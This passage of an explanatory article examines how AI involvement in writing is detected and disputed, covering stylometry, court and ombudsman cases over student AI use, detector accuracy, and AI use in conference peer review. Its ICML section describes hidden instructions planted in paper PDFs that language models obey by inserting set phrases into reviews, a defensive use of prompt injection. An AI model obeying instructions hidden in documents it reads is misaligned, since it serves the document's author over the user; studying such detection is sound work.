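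An editor can change a text more than a co-author can. *The Poetics of the Sentence* describes how Gordon Lish edited Raymond Carver's 1981 story collection, *What We Talk About When We Talk About Love*. Lish cut the collection by more than half, and some stories by almost four-fifths. He also wrote new endings for some stories. His cuts produced much of the minimalist style Carver became famous for.

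Readers know how much Lish edited the stories because Carver's manuscript survived and was later published as *Beginners*. Comparing the two versions doesn't show whether Carver accepted the changes. The New York Review of Books reports that he sent Lish an anguished letter in July 1980, then wrote less than a week later that he was "thrilled". In his last collection, he used his original versions of three of the stories.

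Lish's editing also makes it harder to get a sample of Carver's own style. If an analyst used the 1981 collection as the sample, an unedited Carver story might look as though someone else had written it.

### How AI changes a person's measured style

AI editing can affect the writing habits that authorship methods rely on. Shan and colleagues compared AI-edited texts with the human originals and found that the edited texts used a slightly wider variety of words and had lower entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The clearest sign of editing was a change in lexical density, the share of words that carry content rather than grammatical function.

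This matters for Burrows's Delta because the words whose frequencies it measures are mostly grammatical ones, such as "the" and "of". If a model changes the balance between grammatical and content words, those frequencies change too. Marta's polished report could therefore be further from her old reports than an unpolished one would be, by an amount that depends on the edit. Shan and colleagues found that these features were much better for telling edited texts from AI-generated ones than from human ones. Small changes might leave enough of Marta's style for an analyst to recognise her, but their study tested whether AI had edited a text, not whether its author could still be identified.

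The participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* edited AI drafts to match their own style, which is closer to what Jonas does. The researchers then compared the results with the participants' unassisted writing. In one example, the edits made the draft more like the participant's own writing and less like other AI text, and lowered its Pangram score. In another, they brought the draft no closer to the participant's writing. A match with Jonas's old reports would therefore be some evidence that he had chosen or changed the wording, but it wouldn't prove that he had written the first draft.

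*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, warns that AI-assisted drafting makes authors harder to tell apart and that models can imitate a person's style. It recommends that analysts treat AI involvement as a competing hypothesis, test their methods on texts of the same genre, and report the degree of involvement with a margin of uncertainty instead of a yes-or-no answer. An analyst who considered only whether Marta or another person wrote the report might mistake a model's edits for another person's.

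### When undisputed writing stops being a reliable guide

Forensic linguists have an advantage over AI detectors when they can compare a disputed text with the person's undisputed writing. Marta's second-language English might look unusual beside a general collection of human writing but normal beside her own earlier reports. Several of those reports can also show how much her style varies between clients.

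The comparison works best if the earlier texts are similar in genre, long enough, and free of AI editing. If Marta's client had only her quick emails, a difference between them and the report might reflect the genre rather than the model. Reports from before 2022 would be less likely to contain AI edits, but people's styles change. Coulthard found that both he and Sinclair had come to write longer sentences over about 20 years. Halvani and colleagues' results on scientific papers suggest that old texts can still be useful, though with a substantial risk of error.

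The advantage shrinks as more of a person's known writing passes through a model. If Marta has had AI polish all her reports for years, a new polished report may match them closely, but so may a report the same model wrote from her notes, because the earlier reports would contain the model's style as well as hers. An analyst would need some of her unpolished writing to tell the two reports apart, and someone who began working after chatbots became common may have very little.

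## Disputes over suspected AI use: what decided them

Schools and universities have decided many disputes over suspected AI use, often needing to find only that it was more likely than not. Some of the students they punished have gone to court. Courts consider whether the institution followed its own rules and had a reasonable basis for its finding, but they rarely decide for themselves whether the student used AI. A student can therefore win or lose in court without a judge deciding whether they cheated.

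### Pasted text and an admission

In late 2023, two students at Hingham High School in Massachusetts wrote a script for a history documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. Their teacher said she had told the class they could use AI to brainstorm, but not for their notes, script or final project. The school concluded that the pair had pasted AI-generated text into the script. It gave one of them a Saturday detention and zero on two of the assignment's six parts, and his parents sued. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Levenson, 2024), a federal magistrate judge refused to order the school to raise his grade or clear his record while the case went on.

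Unusually, both sides agreed that the two students had used AI but disagreed about how. The parents accepted that the students had used it for the initial outline and research, which is close to what the teacher allowed. The school said AI had written parts of the script.

Turnitin, a service that checks student work for copying and AI text, had flagged parts of the script. The teacher then looked at the document's revision history, which showed large pasted passages and that the student had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while others in the class had spent seven to nine hours. The footnotes cited books that don't exist, including one by "Jane Doe". When the head of social studies questioned him, the student said he had used Grammarly to generate ideas and create parts of the script. In a later meeting he described the prompt he had typed.

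The invented books alone wouldn't have settled the matter. Students could use AI to find sources, so someone who got a reading list from a model and wrote every sentence himself might have ended up with the same footnotes. The 52 minutes are also ambiguous, because he had a partner and could have drafted the script somewhere else. But his English teacher had told her class to write in the assigned document and not to paste in blocks of text, which made it harder to argue that he had drafted it elsewhere. The admission removed most of the remaining doubt.

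Levenson grouped the revision-history tools with the AI detectors as tools for identifying AI use. The revision-history tools were much better evidence here, because they recorded the pasting instead of inferring AI use from the prose. The family's lawyer questioned the tools' accuracy, but Levenson didn't have to assess it, since nobody disputed that the students had used AI.

Nobody estimated what share of the script the model wrote, and the teacher's rule made that unnecessary. The rule allowed AI for brainstorming but not for writing, so pasting in a few paragraphs would have broken it as clearly as pasting in a whole script. The script's quality was little help in telling which way AI had been used. The teacher said she would have given it 24 points out of 30 on quality alone.

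The ruling was preliminary, and the family's lawyer said the case would continue, according to Route Fifty's *Judge rebuffs family’s bid to change grade in AI cheating case* (2024).

### Answers that resembled ChatGPT's

Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, faced a stricter rule. The instructions for his August 2024 exam banned AI tools "in any part of this exam" (McKenzie, 2025, *Order of Dismissal*). Using a model to correct his grammar would have broken that rule, as would using it to write the answers. Yang denied using AI. A five-member panel unanimously found that he had probably used it, and the university expelled him.

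According to Brown's *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (2026), the panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and didn't rely on detectors. It also pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony. *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), the law firm LCW's summary of a related federal ruling, gives more detail about the graders' reasons. The graders thought the answers didn't fit Yang's earlier writing and contained ideas the course hadn't covered. They also compared the answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical examples and phrasing, with exact matches in several places.

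How much these matches prove depends on what matched. A long identical sentence suggests copying, as Coulthard argued, but a well-prepared student and a chatbot might easily choose the same standard example. The best comparison would have been with exam answers from students known not to have used AI. If those also resembled ChatGPT's, the resemblance in Yang's answers would be weak evidence of AI use.

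Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing to challenge the comparison. The chair stopped him, saying that the panel doesn't create new evidence at hearings. New answers could have shown how much ChatGPT's output varied between attempts, though the advocate would have chosen the prompts.

The graders' ability to recognise AI writing is harder to evaluate. In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, five experienced readers were almost never wrong when they voted, but some of them made many mistakes individually. Those readers judged articles by strangers, whereas the Minnesota graders knew whose exam they were reading and formed their view as a committee. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four separate judgements would be.

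Some of the professors also had an earlier reason to suspect Yang. TechSpot reports that a year before the exam, he had submitted homework that still contained an instruction to "make it more casual, like a foreign student write but no ai". He said he had used AI only to check his English, and he received a warning. A leftover prompt is about as direct as evidence in a finished text can be, but it doesn't show who wrote the first version. Yang might have been trying to make his own corrected English sound like him again, or to disguise an answer written by AI.

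Brown reports that the university found Yang had more likely than not used AI on the exam. McKenzie, a state administrative law judge who dismissed Yang's separate complaint about his personal data, describes a stronger finding, that AI had generated the answers and Yang hadn't written them. The exam rule required only the weaker finding.

The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026 because substantial evidence supported the panel's decision. *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the judge in the federal case found no evidence that the decision lacked a rational basis. Both courts had to decide only whether the university could reasonably have thought that Yang used AI, not whether Yang actually did.

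### A detector score of 100%

Adelphi University in New York had much less evidence against Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism. In November 2024, his history professor gave him a zero for an essay that Turnitin had scored as 100% AI-generated. Newby, who had written it with help from a tutor in a university support programme, denied using AI. Adelphi found that he had broken its academic integrity code and told him to attend a plagiarism workshop. In January 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a state court ruling, annulled the finding and ordered the university to remove it from his record.

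Marber relied heavily on an email the professor sent Newby after the decision. The professor had expected the integrity office to reach its own conclusion, and he advised Newby to write back "simply reminding" the office that he disagreed and that AI hadn't written the essay. The professor might have been withdrawing his accusation or only suggesting what Newby could say. Marber decided that the email at least undermined the accusation, which left the university's decision without a valid basis.

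She also found faults in the procedure. Adelphi had not given Newby the chance to consult an adviser of his choice, and the officer who issued the decision also handled the appeal. That officer hadn't considered the results Newby's parents had obtained from two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT. Newby said both gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written.

Marber did not find that Orion Newby had written the essay without AI, although *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*, from CBS News, reported that the court had. She also didn't decide which detector was right, only that the university should have considered the results in Newby's favour. Those results are weak evidence by themselves, because a student who had used AI could try detectors until one missed it, just as a suspicious teacher could try them until one flagged the essay.

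It is also unclear what Newby had told his professor about Grammarly. The professor reported that Newby said he had used it but that AI hadn't fabricated the essay. In court, Newby said he had denied using Grammarly to write the essay. Both accounts could be true, because Grammarly can correct commas or write whole passages, as it did for the student in Hingham. Asking students whether they used Grammarly therefore reveals little about how much AI did. To find that out, the professor would have had to ask which features Newby used and on which sentences.

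Marber did not need to examine how often Turnitin makes mistakes. In the United States, a detector's advertised accuracy has been challenged under consumer protection law. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. According to the Commission's complaint, independent testing found the detector only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. If half the texts in such a test were AI-written, tossing a coin would score about 50%.

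The Commission alleged that Workado's detector relied on a model trained or fine-tuned to classify academic writing, although the company had claimed much broader training material. The settlement bars Workado from advertising its detector's accuracy without reliable evidence. It applies only to one company's product, and because the case settled, no court tested the 98% or 53% figure. But the gap between them shows why a disciplinary panel should ask what kinds of text a vendor used to measure its detector's accuracy.

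### Oral questioning, notes and drafts

Students in England and Wales can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), about how their university treated them. In July 2025, the OIA published summaries of six complaints involving AI. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports that the OIA also urged universities to remember the limitations of detectors and to consider whether these tools might be biased against disabled students or international students whose first language isn't English.

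Several of these universities responded to a Turnitin flag by questioning the student in an oral exam, or viva. In one case from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), the examiners decided that an international student hadn't shown that they understood the coursework well or had written it. The university gave the work a zero. The student said they no longer remembered the work well because so much time had passed since they submitted it. They also said they had used Grammarly, but believed the university allowed this because English wasn't their first language. The OIA found the complaint justified.

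Delay makes a viva less reliable because an honest author can forget why they chose a source, and someone who submitted an AI-written essay has time to study it.

A poor performance in a viva also doesn't identify a model as the source, since the student might have got the essay from a chatbot, a friend or both. In another case, the OIA describes a student who couldn't satisfy the examiners in a viva after Turnitin reported a high percentage of AI text. A panel read the transcript and found both unacknowledged AI material and collusion with another person. The OIA found the student's complaint partly justified.

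Questioning was most useful when it led to an admission. The OIA reports that a student whose dissertation had raised concerns told the examiners that AI had helped write it. The university's submission form asked students to declare and briefly describe any AI use, but the student had not done so. The university gave the dissertation a zero, and the OIA rejected the student's complaint. The form made the case easier to decide, because the university could prove undeclared use without determining how much of the dissertation AI had written.

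Notes and drafts can fail to persuade a university. In a case described by the OIA, a student with autism offered details of their preparation, planning and notes, but was too unwell to attend the hearing. The panel compared the essay with the student's other work, found misconduct and gave a mark of zero. A difference in style could have meant that AI wrote the essay, but the student might also have had more time for it or been writing about a less familiar subject.

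In a postgraduate's case, the university suspected that a model had invented some of the references. The student said they had probably recorded them incorrectly, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The OIA reports that the university still upheld the allegation. These references were weaker evidence than the ones in Hingham, where nobody found a real book matching the "Jane Doe" reference. People often get a title or date wrong when they copy out many references, and a real source that closely matches the faulty one supports that explanation.

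Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, argues that detectors can't tell whether AI helped with the writing or did it, and that universities should assess how a piece of writing develops. He founded a company that sells technology for this, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The Hingham case partly supports him, because the revision history helped to distinguish permitted brainstorming from pasted text. But he goes too far when he writes that a paraphrasing tool can't fake a history of drafts. A determined student could ask a chatbot for a clumsy first version and several improved ones, then type them in over a few weeks.

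Students can also accuse markers of using AI. An MBA student complained that the feedback on their dissertation was generic and said a detector had shown that AI wrote part of the feedback. The university replied that the marker hadn't used AI and that markers followed a standard scheme and a set template. The OIA rejected the complaint. A template would explain why the feedback sounded generic, but it wouldn't show how carefully the marker had read the dissertation.

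### Editors who screen submissions

A magazine or client can turn down a piece of writing without proving that AI was used. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes the case of Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, who sent a writing sample to a prospective client. The client replied that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw says she wrote all of it herself.

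McGraw assured the client of this but didn't pursue the dispute, because the job was minor. The client hired someone else and told NPR that the choice was based on experience and fit, not the detectors. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags. Nobody had to examine her drafts or give a reasoned decision, so no one has tested her account of the sample or the client's account of the choice.

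*Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when it temporarily stopped accepting them. Its editor, Neil Clarke, estimates that his workload has grown by about 30%. He doesn't screen manuscripts with AI detectors, but he thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. When editors suspect AI use, he advises that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation". This protects writers' reputations, but writers who aren't told of the suspicion can't respond to it.

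Detectors can mistake published human writing for AI text. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that text from a language model's training data tends to be unusually predictable to that model, which can mislead detectors that rely on predictability. This might explain why, in late 2022, a detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage from a 2019 book by the science blogger Janelle Shane. McGraw's sample was unpublished, so it wouldn't have been misjudged for this reason, though its style could still have resembled a model's.

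Max Spero, the chief executive of Pangram, acknowledged to NPR that his company's detector can make mistakes, especially on short texts. Jabarian and Imas found that the detector almost never flagged human writing as AI-generated, though it made slightly more errors on short passages. NPR also cites a June 2026 comparison of four detectors on 160 academic papers, in which Pangram was the most consistently accurate. It detected AI use in 37 of 40 papers that combined human and AI writing, and in 37 of 40 in which a person had rewritten AI text.

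Those results are a reasonable defence of Pangram for detecting AI use. They don't help an editor who accepts AI polishing but not AI drafts, because detecting AI in both kinds of paper doesn't distinguish between them. They also can't settle McGraw's case, since NPR doesn't name the detectors her client used.

In May 2026, the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, compared the atmosphere around detectors to witch hunts, while accepting that undetected AI books also damage readers' trust. McGraw now avoids certain words and constructions, has given up em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping that inconsistency will make her writing look human. If many writers do the same, detectors will have to classify human prose that has been altered to pass them.

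### Which disputes lead to a ruling

These cases don't show how often accusations are wrong. The OIA's *Casework note* says that the OIA still receives few complaints about AI, almost all from students who have been through a misconduct procedure. Its case summaries don't include students who accepted a penalty, rightly or wrongly, or students whose teachers suspected them and then accepted their explanation.

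Many more disputes never reach court because litigation is expensive. Newby's only penalty was a workshop, but his mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs because a second finding could have led to expulsion. Most students in his position would probably attend the workshop, even if they had written every word themselves. So wrongful accusations with mild penalties are among the least likely to reach a judge.

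Students who cheat without being detected never have to explain a revision history or sit a viva, so a university that counted only its disputed cases would learn nothing about them. Goldbach cites research that England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE published in November 2026. Drawing on the views of 244 staff and 91 students, it concluded that students could frequently use AI in ways that nobody can reliably detect.

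## Peer review: estimates across many reviews and a test with planted phrases

Machine-learning conferences each collect thousands of peer reviews, in which researchers assess one another's papers, and some conferences publish them all. These reviews give a much broader view of AI use than disputed cases do. Many conferences let reviewers use AI to polish a review but not to assess the paper, so their reviews are the best evidence so far on whether anyone can enforce that distinction.

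### Estimating a share without judging any single review

Yu and colleagues found AI text hard to identify in an individual review. Estimating how much AI text a large collection contains is easier, because nobody has to decide which reviews contain it. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treated the collection as a mixture of two kinds of sentence. (Weixin Liang, the first author, also led the study of TOEFL essays.) Their formula is

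P = (1 − α)P_human + αP_AI.

P_human is the probability of a given sentence when a person writes, P_AI is its probability when a model writes, and α is the share of sentences that come from the model.

Suppose the word "commendable" appears in 1% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences. If it appears in 2.8% of the sentences in a new collection, then α, the share written by AI, must be 0.2, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. This estimate doesn't tell us which sentences the model wrote. People would have written 0.8 of every 2.8 sentences containing "commendable", so anyone who attributed all of them to a model would be wrong 29% of the time.

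Liang and colleagues used all adjectives except technical terms. To estimate P_human, they counted how often each one appeared in reviews for ICLR from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT. To estimate P_AI, they gave a model the same reviewing instructions and counted the adjectives in its reviews. They then chose the α that maximises

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P_human(xᵢ) + αP_AI(xᵢ)],

where xᵢ is the i-th sentence in the collection. This is the share of AI text that makes the observed sentences most probable.

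They tested the method on collections they mixed themselves, so they knew the true share. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of it for reviews from ICLR 2023 and within 2.4 points for conferences that had supplied none of the reference text. The best ordinary detector they tried was off by up to 6.2 points in the first case and 11.2 in the second. The next table gives their estimates for real reviews. CoRL is a robotics conference and EMNLP a conference on language processing.

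| Conference | Last reviews before ChatGPT | First reviews after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% |

The true share before ChatGPT was presumably close to zero, so the first column roughly shows the method's error. Estimates for 15 *Nature* journals didn't rise significantly. All these figures describe the first year or so of ChatGPT and are weak evidence of how common AI use is now.

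Liang and colleagues also found higher estimates among reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and among reviews whose writers reported low confidence. Reviewers may have turned to AI because they were hurried or unsure, but the data can't establish why.

### What the share means when reviewers polish

The formula assumes that either a person or a model wrote each sentence, so it has no category for a sentence that a reviewer wrote and a model polished. Suppose every reviewer wrote their own review, then had a model polish it, which raised the frequency of "commendable" from 1% to 2.8%. The estimate based on that word would again be 0.2, even though no model had written a sentence from scratch.

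To see how much this matters, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct typos and grammar in human reviews, and the estimate rose only slightly. When they had a model reduce human reviews to outlines and expand the outlines into full reviews, the method counted nearly all of the expanded text as AI-written. So α mostly leaves out proofreading but includes reviews in which a model wrote up a person's points, and polishing that rephrases whole sentences falls somewhere in between.

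The 10.6% for ICLR therefore estimates how much of the wording came from a model. Reviewers could have handed over a far smaller share of their judgements. Liang and colleagues doubted that many reviewers had ChatGPT write entire reviews, and noted that reviewers using it to expand their own bullet points could have produced similar estimates.

### ICLR reviews in 2025 and 2026

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, applied the same formula to each review separately and counted a review as AI-assisted if its α was above 0.15. By this measure, AI had assisted 15.5% of reviews at ICLR 2024 and 26.65% at ICLR 2025, but only 3.31% of the papers submitted in 2025. It had also assisted up to 49% of the 2025 metareviews, in which a senior researcher weighs the reviews and recommends a decision.

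These percentages are shares of reviews above a threshold, so they can't be compared with Liang and colleagues' 10.6%, which is a share of sentences. They are also less reliable. Chance variations in word choice mostly cancel out across 28,000 reviews, whereas a single short review can exceed the threshold because its reviewer likes the word "commendable". The reference word frequencies came from abstracts of computer science papers, which may differ from reviews.

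The scores suggest that AI-assisted reviewers didn't simply submit ratings chosen by AI. When a human-written paper had reviews written both with and without AI assistance, the scores in the AI-assisted reviews were 0.24 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. Sharma and colleagues then had GPT-4o review a sample of papers by itself. It gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality, and rated human-written ICLR papers 1.6 points higher than people did. If the AI-assisted reviewers had submitted scores like these, the gap would have been much larger.

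This suggests that most of those reviewers did at least some of the judging, though they might instead have asked the model to be harsher or used a different model. The clue is also becoming less useful as models improve. King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that, on every measure they could construct, AI reviews are now better than reviews by well-paid human experts. A score that tracks a paper's quality therefore no longer suggests that a person chose it.

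The most widely quoted figure for ICLR 2026 comes from the company that makes the Pangram detector. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) used EditLens to sort all the reviews into five categories, from fully human to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and more than half as having some AI involvement. As a check, Emi also ran it on reviews from 2022. It classified about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated.

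That check makes it very unlikely that many of the 15,899 reviews were untouched human writing, but it didn't include human reviews that a model had polished. In tests by Saha, Juneja and colleagues, Pangram labelled about 3% of polished reviews "AI". Even if all the remaining ICLR reviews had been polished, errors at that rate would account for only two or three of the 21 percentage points. Reviews that a model expanded from a person's key points are a bigger problem. Pangram labelled 93% of those "AI", so the 21% could include many reviews by people who formed their own opinions and left the writing to a model.

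Emi argues that reviewers were using AI to judge papers as well as to write the reviews, because scores rose with the amount of AI in the review. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports average scores of roughly 4.1 for fully human reviews and 4.4 for fully AI-generated ones. Emi reasons that the averages should have been the same if AI had only reworded people's opinions. But lenient reviewers may be more likely to use AI, or the papers reviewed with AI may have been better. Comparing reviews of the same paper, as Sharma and colleagues did, controls for paper quality but not for reviewers' leniency.

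ICLR used detectors to choose which reviews to examine more closely, and didn't punish anyone based on a detector score. It asked area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee each paper's reviews, to look for concrete faults such as false claims or invented references. Reviewers responsible for very poor reviews of this kind could have their own papers rejected. This approach avoids measuring how much AI did, but it wouldn't penalize a reviewer who submitted a model's accurate assessment as their own.

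### Two policies at ICML 2026

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. For 2026, its organisers surveyed past reviewers, but only 74 replied. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a complete ban, about 30% strongly preferred permission to use models, and about 70% said they were likely to use a model for polishing. The organisers decided to have two policies.

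Under Policy A, reviewers couldn't use language models at any stage, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. Under Policy B, they could give the paper to a model that met certain privacy conditions and ask it to explain concepts, look for related work and polish their review. They couldn't ask it to summarise the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review.

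ICML also gave an example of how to work under Policy B. The reviewer reads the paper with a model's help, writes down the paper's strengths and weaknesses and an overall judgement without the model, and then has the model polish the text. The policy didn't require reviewers to submit the unpolished version, which would have been the best evidence that they had followed this order.

Authors could require Policy A for their paper, but any of them who also reviewed for the conference then had to be willing to follow it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors did this for 29% of the papers in the main track. Half of the reviewers said they would accept either policy. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either was fine, so no reviewer was forced to follow the ban.

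The organisers knew that Policy B would be harder to enforce. They wrote beforehand that allowing polishing would prevent them from using certain detection tools, and that they couldn't realistically enforce parts of the policy, such as the privacy conditions.

### Two phrases out of 170,000

To enforce Policy A, the organisers tested whether a language model had read the paper. They built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added instructions to the PDF, invisible to an ordinary reader, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. If both appeared in the submitted review, a model had very probably read the PDF and supplied some of the review's wording.

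In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report that most of the models they tried shortly before the submission deadline followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time.

False positives are rare because the phrases are drawn at random. Suppose a reviewer who never uses AI writes a review that happens to contain 10 of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that one randomly drawn phrase is among those 10 is 1 in 17,000, and the chance that both drawn phrases are is about 1 in 290 million. Across 53,000 such reviews, roughly the number written under Policy A, the chance of at least one false match, known as the family-wise error rate, would be about 1 in 5,500. The organisers calculated a lower rate of 1 in 10,000.

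The calculation doesn't depend on anyone's writing style. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who developed the approach, point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that a style-based detector can have a low average error rate and still wrongly flag the same person repeatedly, because that person's natural style resembles what the detector classifies as AI writing. A reviewer's habits can't make two phrases drawn by someone else more likely to match. The paper's tests produced no false positives in more than ten thousand reviews.

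The one remaining innocent explanation was that a reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it in the review, so a person read every flagged review before the organisers acted.

The organisers had much lower expectations of how many violations they would catch. A model might not follow the instruction, and the phrases would reach the conference only if the reviewer gave the PDF to a model and submitted its wording largely unchanged. The method was also public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues expected to catch only some of the most careless use.

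### A ban on all use, and a line between polishing and judging

The test flagged 795 Policy A reviews by 506 reviewers, and the organisers deleted these reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 51 had used a model for more than half of their reviews, and the organisers removed them from the conference. Each ICML submission must have one of its authors nominated as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 had been nominated this way. The organisers rejected the 497 papers for which they had been nominated, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 flagged reviewers had no active submission that depended on their reviewing.

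The organisers ran the same test on about 34,000 reviews written under Policy B. Kim and colleagues report that it flagged around 2.9% of them, nearly twice the rate under Policy A. The organisers took no action because these reviewers were allowed to give the paper to a model. A reviewer might have asked a model to explain a proof, written her own assessment, and then pasted it into the same conversation for polishing. Because the model would still have the PDF, it might add the two phrases even though every judgement in the review was hers. Another reviewer might have asked the model to write the whole assessment, and his review would also contain the phrases.

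The planted phrases were strong evidence that a model had read the paper and shaped the review, but they didn't show what the reviewer had asked it to do. That was enough to enforce a ban on all use, since any request broke the rule, but not to enforce Policy B's distinction between polishing and judging. Even under Policy A, Agarwal and colleagues claimed only that the reviewers had used a model at some point, and said they weren't judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

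Other evidence suggests that many more reviewers broke the rules. Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey after the review process ended. They also used Pangram to classify reviews by people whom the organisers had randomly assigned to one of two policies.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews flagged by the planted phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who reported a forbidden use | 22.5% | 36.5% |
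| Reviews that Pangram classified as AI or mixed | 52% | 65% |

The 506 flagged reviewers were about 5% of everyone under Policy A. The survey excluded reviewers whom the organisers had already caught. If its figure of 22.5% held for all the reviewers who hadn't been caught, the planted phrases caught fewer than one in five of those who broke the ban. This estimate is rough because only about 7% of eligible reviewers completed the survey, and they may have been more or less honest than the rest.

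Pangram's 52% is higher still. Some reviewers may not have admitted using AI, even anonymously. Others may have used a grammar checker, which Policy A tolerated and which can lead Pangram to label a review "Mixed".

Among surveyed reviewers under Policy B, about 24% had a model brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% had it draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% had it identify strengths or weaknesses, all of which the policy forbade. The policy didn't explicitly allow or forbid many other uses. For example, 41% had a model check the paper's technical correctness, although finding an error in a proof is surely part of assessing a paper. Some reviewers said they hadn't known which uses were allowed, and one said they sometimes changed a final judgement because of the model's influence. Even with a complete record of reviewers' conversations with models, the organisers would have faced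 hard decisions about which requests counted as judging.

### Objections to the hidden text

NeurIPS also put hidden instructions in papers in 2026, to enforce a rule against uploading them to chatbots, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Auer said the hidden text also misled him into recommending rejection of the first paper he reviewed, because he assumed that its authors were trying to manipulate AI reviewers. He withdrew the recommendation after finding similar text in a second paper. Any other reviewers who made the same mistake might not have realised it.

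NeurIPS said it was telling reviewers who reported the text not to penalise the papers, but this doesn't protect a paper whose reviewer notices the text and doesn't report it. A conference could reduce the risk by telling all its reviewers in advance that it plants such text, though this would also warn the people it hopes to catch.

Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a poor mechanism that might filter out some bad reviews without solving peer review's larger problems. She thought reviewers got too much of the blame because they are the visible point of failure. The ICML survey partly supports her view, since many of the reviewers who admitted inappropriate AI use mentioned their workload.

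Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and helped develop the method, replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible". He said researchers had shown overwhelming support because they were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI reviews without any effort. Some respondents to the ICML survey did praise the method, although several called it already obsolete. Shah makes a convincing case for enforcing a ban that reviewers had agreed to, but he doesn't address Auer's worry about authors who lose a fair review because someone misread the hidden text. Rejecting a paper also punishes co-authors who had no part in the violation.

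The method's protection against false accusations also depends on details that a conference may keep secret. The Transmitter reports that the NeurIPS phrases include "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. Atito saw the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If NeurIPS used a few stock phrases throughout, the 1-in-10,000 calculation for ICML wouldn't apply, and the error rate would depend on how often people use those phrases. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details because that would make the method less effective.

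### What changed when reviewers could use AI

ICML's two policies also allowed an experiment that avoids the weakness of comparing people who choose AI with people who don't. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to Policy A and left 15,191 under Policy B, where reviewers under either policy could assess them. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in the results. The conference accepted 27.0% of the Policy A papers and 26.5% of the Policy B papers, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6.

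Reviews of papers under Policy B were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated those reviews slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, the difference in ratings fell by half.

A second comparison randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to one policy or the other and covered 940 papers with reviews from both groups. The two groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points. Reviewers under Policy B again wrote slightly more, but this time area chairs rated the two groups' reviews about equally.

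The experiment could have missed an effect of AI on reviewers' judgements because it compared rules, and many reviewers in both groups used AI. Pangram detected it in only about 13 more of every 100 reviews under Policy B than under Policy A. Suppose AI help raises a reviewer's score by 0.14 points, about the gap that Sharma and colleagues found, converted to ICML's shorter scale. The two groups' averages would then differ by only about 0.02 points. The second comparison has a margin of error of about 0.07 points, so it couldn't have detected a difference that small.

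The results are still useful to a conference choosing between these two rules, because they suggest that Policy B would do little to change which papers the conference accepts. They don't show whether reviewers under either policy reached their own conclusions, because a person and a model can independently give the same paper the same score.

### Conferences that supply the AI themselves

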